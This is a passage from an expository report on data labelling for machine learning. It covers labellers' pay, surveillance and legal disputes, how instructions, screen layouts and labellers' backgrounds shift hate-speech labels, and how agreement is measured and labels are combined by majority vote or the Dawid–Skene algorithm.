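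In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers from six countries did the research themselves by questioning their colleagues. Mophat Okinyi studied what happened after the platform Remotasks closed thousands of African accounts in March 2024, and Alexis Chávez found that Mechanical Turk pays some Latin American workers in Amazon gift cards. The organisers did not aim for a representative sample. Insiders can learn about practices that confidentiality agreements hide from a visiting academic, but they have a stake in the findings.

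Conditions vary widely between platforms. Fairwork's *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025) scored 16 online platforms on ten tests of fair pay, contracts and management. Three platforms scored 8, two scored 7, and eight scored no more than 2. A platform earns a point only if there is evidence that it meets the test, so one that discloses little may score lower than it deserves. Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025) adds that only four of the 16 ensured that workers earned the minimum wage. Some platforms do meet most of the tests, which shows that poor conditions can be avoided in online work.

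### Flexibility, and what the companies reply

Scale AI told SOMO that such platforms offer flexible earnings to people who choose when and how much they work. Many labellers agree that flexibility matters. In the American survey, 34 per cent of respondents reported a disability, and interviewees valued being able to take breaks, care for children or avoid an office. One had switched to online work after catching COVID-19 three times at an on-site job. A Telus worker in Virginia said the job "could be perfect" if the company dealt with some of the problems.

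Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Appen said it introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and gives its workers access to counselling. Dias's Brazilian interviews date from 2023 and 2024, so we can't tell from them whether the new rates made a difference.

Defenders of the industry can also argue that people accept the work because it beats their alternatives. *Discipline and Label* (2024) observes that machine-learning research and economics usually treat labelling as a voluntary exchange, and criticises them for overlooking the difference in power between the two sides. One contribution to the Data Workers' Inquiry, by Roukaya al-Hammada, takes its title from a Syrian refugee in Lebanon: "If I had another job, I would not accept data annotation tasks." Both sides could quote this, because it shows that the refugee lacked a real choice and also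 that losing the work would have made things worse. The redundancies in Nairobi hurt for the same reason. This is a good argument against just withdrawing the work from poor countries, but it doesn't justify unpaid tests or unexplained suspensions, which a client could end while keeping the work where it is.

### Disputes and rules

On 12 June 2026 the ILO, a United Nations agency, adopted the first international labour standard for platform work, the *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026*. It covers online work as well as jobs such as driving and delivery. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) explains that the convention applies whether or not the law treats a worker as an employee. This matters because independent contractors in the United States have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. Its subjects include pay, data protection and unfair suspension,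 according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*. But an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and those countries must then write it into their own laws.

The European Union's directive on platform work gave member states until 2 December 2026 to change their laws. The directive makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status, and requires a human to make any decision to suspend an account. It protects people who work in the EU, so a labeller in Nairobi gains nothing from it directly.

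Some disputes concern surveillance. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints mainly allege that up to 19 trackers record people's keystrokes and mouse movements on Outlier every few seconds, and that workers must repeatedly submit identity documents and videos of their faces. The regulators have yet to rule. Platforms need some way to detect traded accounts, so part of the dispute will probably be about how much checking that purpose justifies.

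Workers in Kenya have repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and psychological harm. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators who had worked for Meta through contractors could sue Meta itself in Kenya. The court did not decide whether Meta was liable.

Labellers have also won changes by organising. In 2023, American raters of Google's search results got a rise to at least $14 an hour; some had earned as little as $10. In 2024, Google Help contractors at Accenture negotiated a contract that bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements.

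### Whose interpretation ends up in the label

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, argue that the client's views bias labels more than the labellers' own opinions do, although researchers have often looked for the cause in those opinions. In 2019 they spent several weeks at two labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They conducted 24 interviews with labellers, managers and engineers, including some at other companies.

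The team in Buenos Aires normally used classes supplied by the client, but in one trial project a prospective client asked the team to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and define the classes itself. The labellers began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV counted as a car and whether ambulances needed their own class. They found this freedom uncomfortable. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, the quality analyst. A reviewer recalled an earlier project on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client called it wrong, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

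In Sofia, refugees from the Middle East labelled faces by sex, age and one of seven ethnic groups, including "Caucasian", "Japanese" and "Afroamerican". The researchers expected this to be difficult, but Ali, who managed the project, said that nobody had asked any questions about it. When labellers were unsure, the company's founder would ask the client. The founder said that "we usually obey everything that they say".

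In the process Miceli and colleagues describe, the client chooses the classes and has the final say because it pays. Labellers pass their doubts up to reviewers, managers and finally the client, instead of settling them among themselves. Over time the labellers come to see the client's classes as obvious, and nobody records who decided what. The labels then look like plain observations to anyone who uses the finished dataset, although some of them are the client's decisions.

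The fieldwork is good evidence that this happened at the two companies, and managers at three others described similar layers of control. It is weaker evidence about the whole industry, because the researchers chose firms with clear hierarchies, where they expected power to be easier to observe. Many of the labellers in Sofia spoke limited English and simplified their answers, so those who called a task "easy" may have had more to say about it. Miceli and colleagues also didn't compare the labels with an independent standard, so we can't tell from their study whether the client's influence made the labels less accurate.

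Following the client's instructions can make labels better. The Sofia company also marked damage on photographs of cars, apparently for an insurance app, and an insurer needs every labeller to mean the same thing by "severe damage". Labellers told the researchers that clear instructions made their work easier, and Miceli and colleagues say that standardisation isn't harmful in itself. Standardisation makes labels depend less on the individual labeller, which is one sense of neutrality, but it also gives the paying client more influence over them.

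Tying pay to hidden test items does damage when labellers know something the client doesn't. Suppose a labeller for a forum's hate filter recognises an insult as a friendly joke in her own dialect, but expects the moderators' answer to be "hateful". If the post might be a test item, an honest label puts her pay at risk, so she has good reason to give the expected answer, and the moderators never learn that the post was a joke. They could reduce this problem by testing labellers only on clear cases and paying them to flag doubtful ones.

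The petrol station project also shows how a low price can affect quality. To save time, each labeller counted only one type of vehicle, so no two people counted the same thing. Nati asked how the company could then check the counts, and added that the client wouldn't pay for a second count. As a result, nobody could know whether the counts were good.

### Whether better conditions produce better labels

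Critics often claim that bad working conditions also produce bad data. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that the way clients design and manage tasks undermines data quality. UCLA Anderson Review quotes a letter in which American legislators made a similar point to technology companies.

Labellers' accounts make the claim plausible. In the American survey, 69 per cent of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, although the video might last three hours. In Brazil, some of the labellers Dias interviewed were under similar pressure and used ChatGPT to get answers. But none of this measures how many labels were wrong, or how many would have been right with more time or money.

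Experiments on whether paying more improves the work have had mixed results. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to put traffic camera pictures in the right order, and varied the pay at random. Workers who earned more did more tasks but were no more accurate. One reason may be that workers judged the work's worth by the pay offered, since even the better-paid ones thought they deserved more. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for good work instead. These improved quality in tasks such as proofreading, where trying harder finds more mistakes, but not in tasks where extra effort makes little difference.

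What labellers are told about the purpose of their work may also affect how much they do and how well they do it. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2013) hired workers to mark objects in medical images. Those who learned that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers did more work than those who were told nothing, but not significantly better work. A third group, who were told that their labels would be thrown away, did lower-quality work.

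Even rushing labellers does not always make the labels worse. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed people items so quickly that mistakes were certain, then corrected the errors using people's reaction times and by combining several people's answers. For simple judgments, this was often about ten times as fast as ordinary majority voting. The method suits questions such as whether a picture contains a dog, but it wouldn't help someone who has five minutes to check the facts in a long essay.

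These four experiments mostly used short tasks on one platform. There is little evidence about what happens to people who depend on labelling for months, work at night or fear suspension, and we can't infer from any of the four how doubling a salary in Nairobi would affect the labels. Higher pay might improve labels indirectly by keeping experienced people, since respondents to the American survey had typically been with their employer for only a year. A contractor could test this by randomly assigning different rates and time limits to similar teams, then having specialists recheck a sample of each team's labels without knowing which team made them.

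The case for treating labellers better does not depend on whether it improves their labels. A labeller who spends an hour on work that the client keeps has a claim to be paid for it. If accuracy were the only reason to pay labellers properly, the result from Mason and Watts would be an argument for paying them less. Even a well-paid team would have produced bad labels for ImageNet's class "kleptomaniac", because kleptomania is not visible in a photograph.

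## How instructions, screens and labellers' backgrounds change the labels

When a forum hires people to label posts for its hate filter, their instructions, the design of the screen they work on and the choice of labellers can all change the labels, even if the posts and the classes stay the same. Researchers have measured these effects by giving the same posts to different groups of people.

### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

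*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Under descriptive instructions, labellers give their own view, as in an opinion survey. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs this kind. Under prescriptive instructions, labellers apply a written rule even if they disagree with it, which is what a platform needs if it wants its filter to follow its published policy.

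Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by randomly assigning 60 crowdworkers in Britain to three groups, who all labelled the same 200 tweets. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and could open detailed guidelines. A third group answered the prescriptive question with only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one.

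| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking about criteria made no difference by itself. Labellers with the short definition disagreed about much the same tweets as labellers who gave their opinions, so they probably relied on their own views. Earlier labellers had split two to one on all of these tweets, which makes the effect of the guidelines more impressive.

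Agreement of 94 per cent shows that the labels are reliable, but not that they are valid. The guidelines build in one view of what is hateful, as the forum's ruling on religious mockery does. Even long sets of rules, such as the leaked 300-page set for Facebook's moderators, leave gaps that labellers fill with their own judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline each label is based on. Anyone who later changed a guideline could then find the labels that depended on it.

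Descriptive labelling has its own drawbacks. Representing a population's views of a single post takes dozens or hundreds of labellers from that population, whereas most datasets have three to five per item. And when two labellers disagree, the designer can't easily tell whether they hold different opinions or one of them made a mistake.

Röttger and colleagues argue that the worst choice is not to decide whether labels should apply one rule or survey labellers' opinions. Labellers for the collection from which they drew their tweets worked from a brief definition of hate speech that left them to judge the writer's intent. The resulting labels therefore neither follow one rule consistently nor record opinion in a way anyone can interpret.

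### Examples that workers copy

Instructions usually include examples, and workers can copy more from them than the designer intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for testing how well models understand text. Crowdworkers had written most of the questions after reading instructions with a handful of examples. The researchers identified the most common wording pattern in each dataset's examples, such as questions that begin with "How long". On average, 73 per cent of the examples followed this pattern, and so did 61 per cent of what the workers wrote. In the dataset Quoref, about 36 per cent of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, but nearly 60 per cent of the workers' questions did.

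Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples for two datasets, and the patterns were much rarer without examples. This suggests that the tasks alone don't explain the patterns, though they may account for some of them. A dataset about how long events last, for instance, will contain many questions that begin with "How long" whatever the examples are.

The copying affected what models learned. DROP is a dataset of questions that require arithmetic on a passage of text, and its examples mostly began with "How many". A model trained only on these "How many" questions scored 76 out of 100 on new ones and 32 on the other questions. When the same model was trained on all the questions, it scored 79 on the others, so they weren't inherently harder. Across seven datasets, smaller models trained on all the data still did about 7 per cent worse on data that didn't follow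 the examples' pattern, and larger models did about 3 per cent worse.

Longer lists of examples didn't reliably prevent copying. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a varied and growing pool of examples. They studied people who write text, so their evidence doesn't show how much examples shift the answers of people who only choose between classes.

### Five screens for the same tweets

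Screen layout can change the labels even when the instructions are identical. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) chose 3,000 tweets, including many that earlier labellers had disagreed on. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts.

Everyone read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. It defined offensive language as highly offensive language that doesn't meet that definition, although labellers could mark a tweet as containing both. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and every tweet got three labels of each kind in every layout.

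| Layout | Hateful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C. Two screens per tweet, offence first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D. All tweets for hate, then all again for offence | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E. All tweets for offence, then all again for hate | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Labellers who used layout D called tweets hateful a quarter more often than those who used layout A, or about 600 extra labels in 9,000. The groups had similar demographics, so the layout is the most likely cause.

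Kern and colleagues suspect that layout A, which takes the fewest clicks, is also the most common in practice. It produced the fewest labels of each kind. Labellers may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick two, or seeing the two options together may have led them to look for a distinction. Kern and colleagues can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and they regret not adding a sixth layout with the options in reverse order. Tiredness may explain part of the pattern in layouts D and E, where labellers went through all their tweets twice and marked fewer tweets for whichever question came second.

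The researchers then trained copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. They tested the models on 750 held-back tweets with labels from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes so that guessing scores 50 per cent. For offensive language, balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2 per cent for layout A to 80.2 for layout C. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1 for layout C to 70.4 for layout B. The model trained on layout E's hate-speech labels also needed more tweets than the others to perform acceptably.

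These differences in accuracy are modest, but the models differed more in what they predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the offensive-language predictions of the models for layouts B to E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. The model for layout A agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. Nearly every model scored lower on test labels from certain layouts, and the models did not do best on test labels from their own layout. A developer who collects all the test labels through one layout may therefore attribute a low score to the model when the layout caused it.

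### The order of questions and posts

Kern and colleagues were following up a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, which found a bigger effect of question order. Labellers in that experiment marked 46.6 per cent of the tweets as hateful when the question about hate speech came before the one about offensive language, and 39.3 per cent when it came after. In the later study, switching the order of the two questions for each tweet (layouts B and C) changed the hateful share by only 1.4 points, so designers can expect the order to affect the labels but can't assume by how much.

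The order in which labellers see items also affects the labels. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three crowdsourced datasets that a label depended partly on the item before it. A bad item could pull the next score down, or raise it by making the next item look better in comparison. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one labeller noticed feeling more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and giving the following texts lower scores for subjectivity. It also cites a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues that found order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language.

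Shuffling the posts separately for each labeller is an easy way to reduce the effect of their order. Suppose a mildly rude post comes right after a violent threat and seems harmless by comparison. If every labeller sees the posts in that order, they may all mark the rude post as harmless, and their agreement will make the label look reliable. If each labeller sees a different order, the effect varies between them and tends to cancel out as more people label the post. Shuffling may lower the agreement between labellers, because it turns a shared error into a disagreement that the designer can see.

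### Differences between groups of labellers

Some studies find clear differences between groups. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords.

Conservatives rated the prejudiced posts as less racist than liberals did, with a correlation of −0.44. Squaring that figure shows that politics accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. Answers to a questionnaire on racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, accounted for about 33 per cent. This makes sense because someone who denies that racism is common will see less of it in a post.

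Race and gender mattered less. On average, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 for offensiveness and White participants rated them 3.59, a gap about a third as large as the typical spread between people. The gap between women and men was about the same size. The researchers had expected White labellers to give posts in African American English higher ratings than Black labellers did, but found no clear difference.

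Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary labelling, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The links between raters' beliefs and their ratings were weaker, and politics no longer made a clear difference to ratings of prejudiced posts. But conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and a filter trained on such ratings could learn to remove harmless posts in that dialect.

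The researchers looked for such an effect in Perspective API, a widely used program that scores text for toxicity. Its scores for prejudiced posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings given by people who scored low. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

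For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited Americans of different ages, races and genders to judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe. After the researchers removed careless raters, 104 people remained. Each had rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't be due to the groups seeing different conversations.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) give an example from these data in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. With 350 conversations and groups this small, a few gaps of that size would appear by chance. But the history of lynching gives Black Americans an obvious reason to react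 more strongly to this conversation.

A rater's role can matter as much as background. The DICES conversations also have labels from specialists who write the rules for safety labelling. These differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of the conversations, nearly always because the specialist said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The specialists' labels are the better guide for enforcing the company's rules, but they can't replace the crowd's as a record of what the public finds acceptable.

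People's country affects how harmful they consider some subjects, and hardly matters for others. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which people in eight countries disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in all eight regarded support for mass murder as very harmful.

### Why a labeller's group predicts so little

Other researchers have found that demographic information hardly helps to predict individual labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models on the toxicity labels of 5,002 people, with a separate component for each person. Adding components for the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation didn't significantly improve the predictions. They were no better than when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

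*Beyond Demographics*, by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), extended the test to five tasks, including judging how polite an email is and whether a chatbot's reply is safe. A language model predicted someone's labels much better when its input identified the labeller. Including the labeller's age, gender, race and education helped a little, mainly where an unusual combination of traits identified the person. These traits improved predictions almost not at all for labellers who were absent from the model's training data.

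These findings can all be true, partly because a real difference between group averages may be little use for predicting an individual's ratings. Suppose 500 women and 500 men rate posts for harm from 1 to 5. The women's average is 3.2 and the men's is 3.0, and people typically differ from their own group's average by 0.8. The gap is about four times as large as chance would typically produce, so it is almost certainly real. But gender accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation between people. If we pick one woman and one man at random, the woman will be the stricter rater only 57 per cent of the time. Assuming that individuals resemble their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

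A person's traits also add less to a model's predictions once it has seen 20 of that person's labels. If being a woman affected how someone rated comments, for example, her 20 labels already reflect that. This explains the result for the 5,002 people, who had each labelled about 22 comments, but not why the traits helped so little with new labellers.

Groups of labellers often differ only on particular posts, which matters for new labellers. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed datasets of hateful and offensive language with a method that allowed for how strict each labeller was in general and how severe each post was in general. In two of the datasets, no labeller trait had a clear effect on its own, but in one of those two, older labellers reacted more strongly than younger ones to posts that contained hateful words. The method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain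 effects towards zero, so a trait with no clear effect may still have had some effect.

Accounting for differences between individual labellers also removes some apparent group differences that aren't real. If 10 members of a group label 100 posts each, an analyst who treats the results as 1,000 independent answers may mistake two unusually strict people for a strict group. Earlier researchers had found differences between demographic groups in the offensiveness data that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed. Those differences disappeared in the reanalysis, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that this kind of mistake may be why.

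The text being labelled usually affects the labels most. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of labels for sexist tweets, attributes 92 per cent of the variation to differences between tweets. Labellers' ethnicity also had a significant effect, but their gender and age did not.

The chatbot conversations fit this account. Across the whole collection, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference between most racial groups when they considered race alone. But when they considered race and gender together, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. That finding is based on about two dozen East Asian raters, so it needs repeating with more people.

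Balancing labellers' backgrounds may therefore change few labels overall but matter a great deal for some. If the percentages for the lynching conversation hold more widely, a panel of Black labellers would usually call it unsafe, while a panel of White labellers usually would not.

### Bringing experience to mind

A labeller recorded as a migrant may not think about migration while reading a post. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether the task could prompt such thoughts. Their 104 labellers rated posts about immigration, religion or gender, each written so that people with direct experience might read it differently. Before labelling, 60 of them read a short story on the same subject, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants, and discussed it with an AI interviewer. The software turned their answers into a short first-person account, which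 they could reread as they worked. The other 44 went straight to the posts.

The interviewed labellers gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others, and called 17.3 per cent of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5 per cent. They also agreed less with one another. Recruiting people with relevant experience by itself made no clear difference to harm ratings. The interview had a larger effect on people who hadn't been chosen for such experience.

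Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the interview may have hinted that the researchers expected labellers to find harm. They reply that such a hint would have pushed everyone towards the same answer, but that agreement fell instead. This reply is only partly convincing, because a hint may influence some people more than others, which would also spread the ratings out. The posts were chosen to divide readers, so the effect on ordinary posts would probably be smaller.

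Asking labellers about their backgrounds before they start may change their labels, so designers who only want a record of those backgrounds should ask afterwards, as Aroyo and colleagues did.

### Testing the design before the main job

A designer can check for most of these effects with a pilot:

1. Draw about 200 posts from the real material, including some difficult ones.
2. Randomly assign each labeller to one of two layouts, with the same instructions and the same posts. Shuffle the posts separately for each person.
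3. Show each labeller about 20 of the posts a second time, preferably on another day.
4. Store every label with the labeller's code number, the layout, the post's position and the time taken.
5. After the labelling, ask for an optional profile that covers relevant beliefs and experience as well as age, gender and race.

The repeated posts help to separate opinion from carelessness. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that people who labelled the same items again later gave inconsistent answers in four language tasks. Suppose two labellers disagree on 17 posts in 100. If each also contradicts their own earlier answers on 15 in 100, most of the disagreement may be inconsistency. If each contradicts themselves on only 2, they probably hold different views.

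The number of labellers matters more than the number of posts. Suppose the share of posts that a labeller marks as hateful typically differs from the average by 15 percentage points. With 30 labellers per layout, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 8 points between the layouts, and the pilot would probably miss an effect as large as the one Kern and colleagues found. With 180 per layout, as in their experiment, that gap falls to about 3 points.

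| Result | What it suggests | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The layouts give different shares of hateful posts | The screen affects the labels | Read the posts that changed, and find out which question or button caused it |
| People often contradict their own earlier labels | The posts or rules are unclear, or people are rushing | Clarify the rules and allow more time |
| People are consistent, but groups disagree on certain posts | The groups read those posts differently | For a rule, decide the cases with members of both groups; for a survey, recruit in proportion to the population |
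| People are consistent and disagree, but the profile doesn't explain it | The differences are individual, or the profile missed something | Keep individual labels, and ask labellers for their reasons |
| No clear differences | The design may be sound, or the pilot too small | Check how large a difference the pilot could have detected |

If the layouts produce different labels, the pilot doesn't show which layout is better. When labellers are applying a rule, the people who wrote it can label the disputed posts themselves and see which layout comes closer to what they intended. They can't do this when labellers are giving opinions, because nobody has a set of correct labels to compare them with. Kern and colleagues found no layout that was best overall, and suggest using several so that the quirks of one don't affect every label.

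## Measuring agreement and combining several labels into one

When a forum pays three people to label each post, its moderators usually want to combine the three answers into one. They first need to know how much the labellers agree and why they disagree. A two-to-one split can come from a mistake, a gap in the instructions or a difference of opinion.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who call nearly every post harmless will agree on most posts even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

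| | B: hateful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A: harmless | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 posts, so their observed agreement is 0.85. If they had answered "hateful" at the same rates as before (25 and 30 per cent) but without looking at the posts, both would have said "hateful" to 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of them and "harmless" to 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement of 0.60. Kappa measures how much of the distance from there to perfect agreement the labellers covered:

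κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each class is. If A and B had both said "hateful" to only 2 posts and "harmless" to 83, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still agree on 85 posts, but chance agreement would rise to 0.83 and kappa would fall to 0.13. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) counts this among kappa's shortcomings. The low figure is still informative, because A and B agreed on only 2 of the 17 posts that at least one of them called hateful. The moderators should publish the whole table along with the score.

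Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for a good score. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement, all of which critics have faulted for unrealistic assumptions. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give kappas of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a collection of comments labelled by emotion, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts. They call the first low and the second moderate.

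A small panel can hide disagreement. Three labellers choosing between two classes always produce a majority, and Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2021) warn that this can give researchers false confidence. In their data on online hate, full agreement fell from 28.4 per cent with three labellers to 19.5 per cent with nine. Some of that fall occurs simply because each extra labeller is another person who can dissent.

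### Why labellers can agree and all be wrong

Suppose 6 of the 65 posts that A and B both called harmless contain a coded insult that neither recognised. Those six mistakes count as agreement. If B then learns the code and corrects the six labels, B becomes more accurate, but agreement with A drops to 0.79 and kappa to 0.51, so a manager who looked only at kappa would think B had got worse.

Labellers can agree on a wrong label because they make the same false assumption or read an unclear instruction in the same way. Trying to raise agreement can also change what a team measures. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about labelling trial transcripts for stereotypes about women. Speakers kept interrupting one another, so labellers could not easily tell whether an exchange contained one remark or three. To improve agreement, the team labelled longer passages. A claim repeated within a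 passage then counted only once, although the researcher believed that repetition makes such claims more powerful.

Several of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but felt they needed it for others to accept their data. Few had checked whether a labeller gives the same item the same label when shown it again, and one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." The study also cites a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found only 56 reporting such a check.

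Such checks can reveal a lot of inconsistency. In *Consistency is Key*, labellers contradicted their own earlier answers about 25 per cent of the time, according to *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works on disagreement (Xu and Jurgens, 2026).

### Five sources of bad labels

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers in North America who had all labelled data themselves. They trace bad labels to five sources, each with its own remedy. The examples here apply their definitions to the forum.

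| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the labeller did not follow the instructions | A tired labeller misses a slur in the last line | Give feedback, retrain the labeller or remove their labels |
| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | The rules don't mention jokes within a group | Rewrite the instructions or revise the classes |
| Impossibility: the item lacks the necessary information | The post replies to a picture that someone has deleted | Restore what is missing or drop the item |
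| Subjectivity: the answer depends on the labeller's values or beliefs | Labellers differ over whether mocking a doctrine insults believers | Make the instructions or classes more specific |
| Identity: the wrong kind of labeller answered | A chatbot fills in a survey of members' opinions | Remove labels from outside the intended group |

The remedy for subjectivity suits prescriptive labelling, in which a forum enforces one rule, but it would spoil a survey of members' opinions.

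All five sources can produce the same split vote, so managers need other evidence to tell the sources apart. Besides repeating some items, they can let labellers report that an item can't be labelled, which helps distinguish missing information from unclear rules.

Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers often treated all disagreement as error, and so rejected the work of large numbers of labellers without paying for it. If the instructions are unclear, this punishes people who did nothing wrong, and their replacements face the same unclear instructions.

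### What a majority vote assumes

The commonest way to combine labels is to keep the answer that most labellers gave. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, at least two of them are right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With five people, the figure rises to 94 per cent. Adding labellers therefore repairs random mistakes cheaply, and anyone can check the count.

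The same arithmetic means that adding labellers makes the majority vote less accurate when most people misread an item. If each labeller has only a 40 per cent chance of recognising a coded insult, the majority vote is right 35 per cent of the time with three labellers and only 32 per cent with five. Extra votes from the same kind of people then make the wrong answer look more certain.

A vote also gives a careless labeller as much influence as a careful one. The moderators could correct this if they knew how accurate each person was, but they would normally need the true labels to find out.

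### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way around this problem. Their algorithm estimates the true labels and the labellers' accuracy together, using only the labels people gave:

1. Take the majority answer for each post as a first guess at the truth.
2. Using these guesses, estimate how common each class is. For each labeller, estimate how often they say "hateful" or "harmless" when the truth is hateful, and how often they say each when it is harmless.
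3. Return to each post. For each possible true class, multiply how common the class is by the probability that each labeller would have given the answer they gave. Divide each result by their total to turn it into a probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using these probabilities in place of the first guesses, until they barely change.

Zhao (2026), in *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, a lecture at Brandeis University, says this typically takes 5 to 20 rounds. The lecture also shows how step 2 works with probabilities, using five texts whose probabilities of being positive are 0.10, 0.80, 0.93, 0.05 and 0.90, which add up to 2.78. One labeller called the first four negative, and the probabilities for those four add up to 1.88. The algorithm therefore estimates that this labeller calls 68 per cent of positive texts negative (1.88 / 2.78).

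Suppose the algorithm's final estimates for the forum are that 30 per cent of posts are hateful, that labeller A is right 90 per cent of the time, and that B and C are each right 60 per cent of the time. A labels a post hateful, while B and C label it harmless.

- If the post is hateful, the product is 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0432.
- If it is harmless, the product is 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.0252.

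The probability that the post is hateful is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0252), or about 63 per cent. A majority vote would have labelled it harmless. B and C do only slightly better than tossing a coin, so even together they provide weaker evidence than A does. The result also depends on how common hateful posts are. If only 10 per cent were hateful, the same three answers would give a probability of 31 per cent.

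The method helps most when labellers differ in skill. In Zhao's simulation of 80 items, one of the four labellers answered at random, and the algorithm recovered 78.8 per cent of the true labels, compared with 71.2 per cent for majority vote. When that labeller was right 70 per cent of the time, the gap shrank to about one percentage point. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found an advantage of six to seven points with simulated labellers, which fell to about three when none of them tended to answer wrongly. Simulations can overstate the method's advantage, because researchers often generate the labels exactly as the algorithm assumes.

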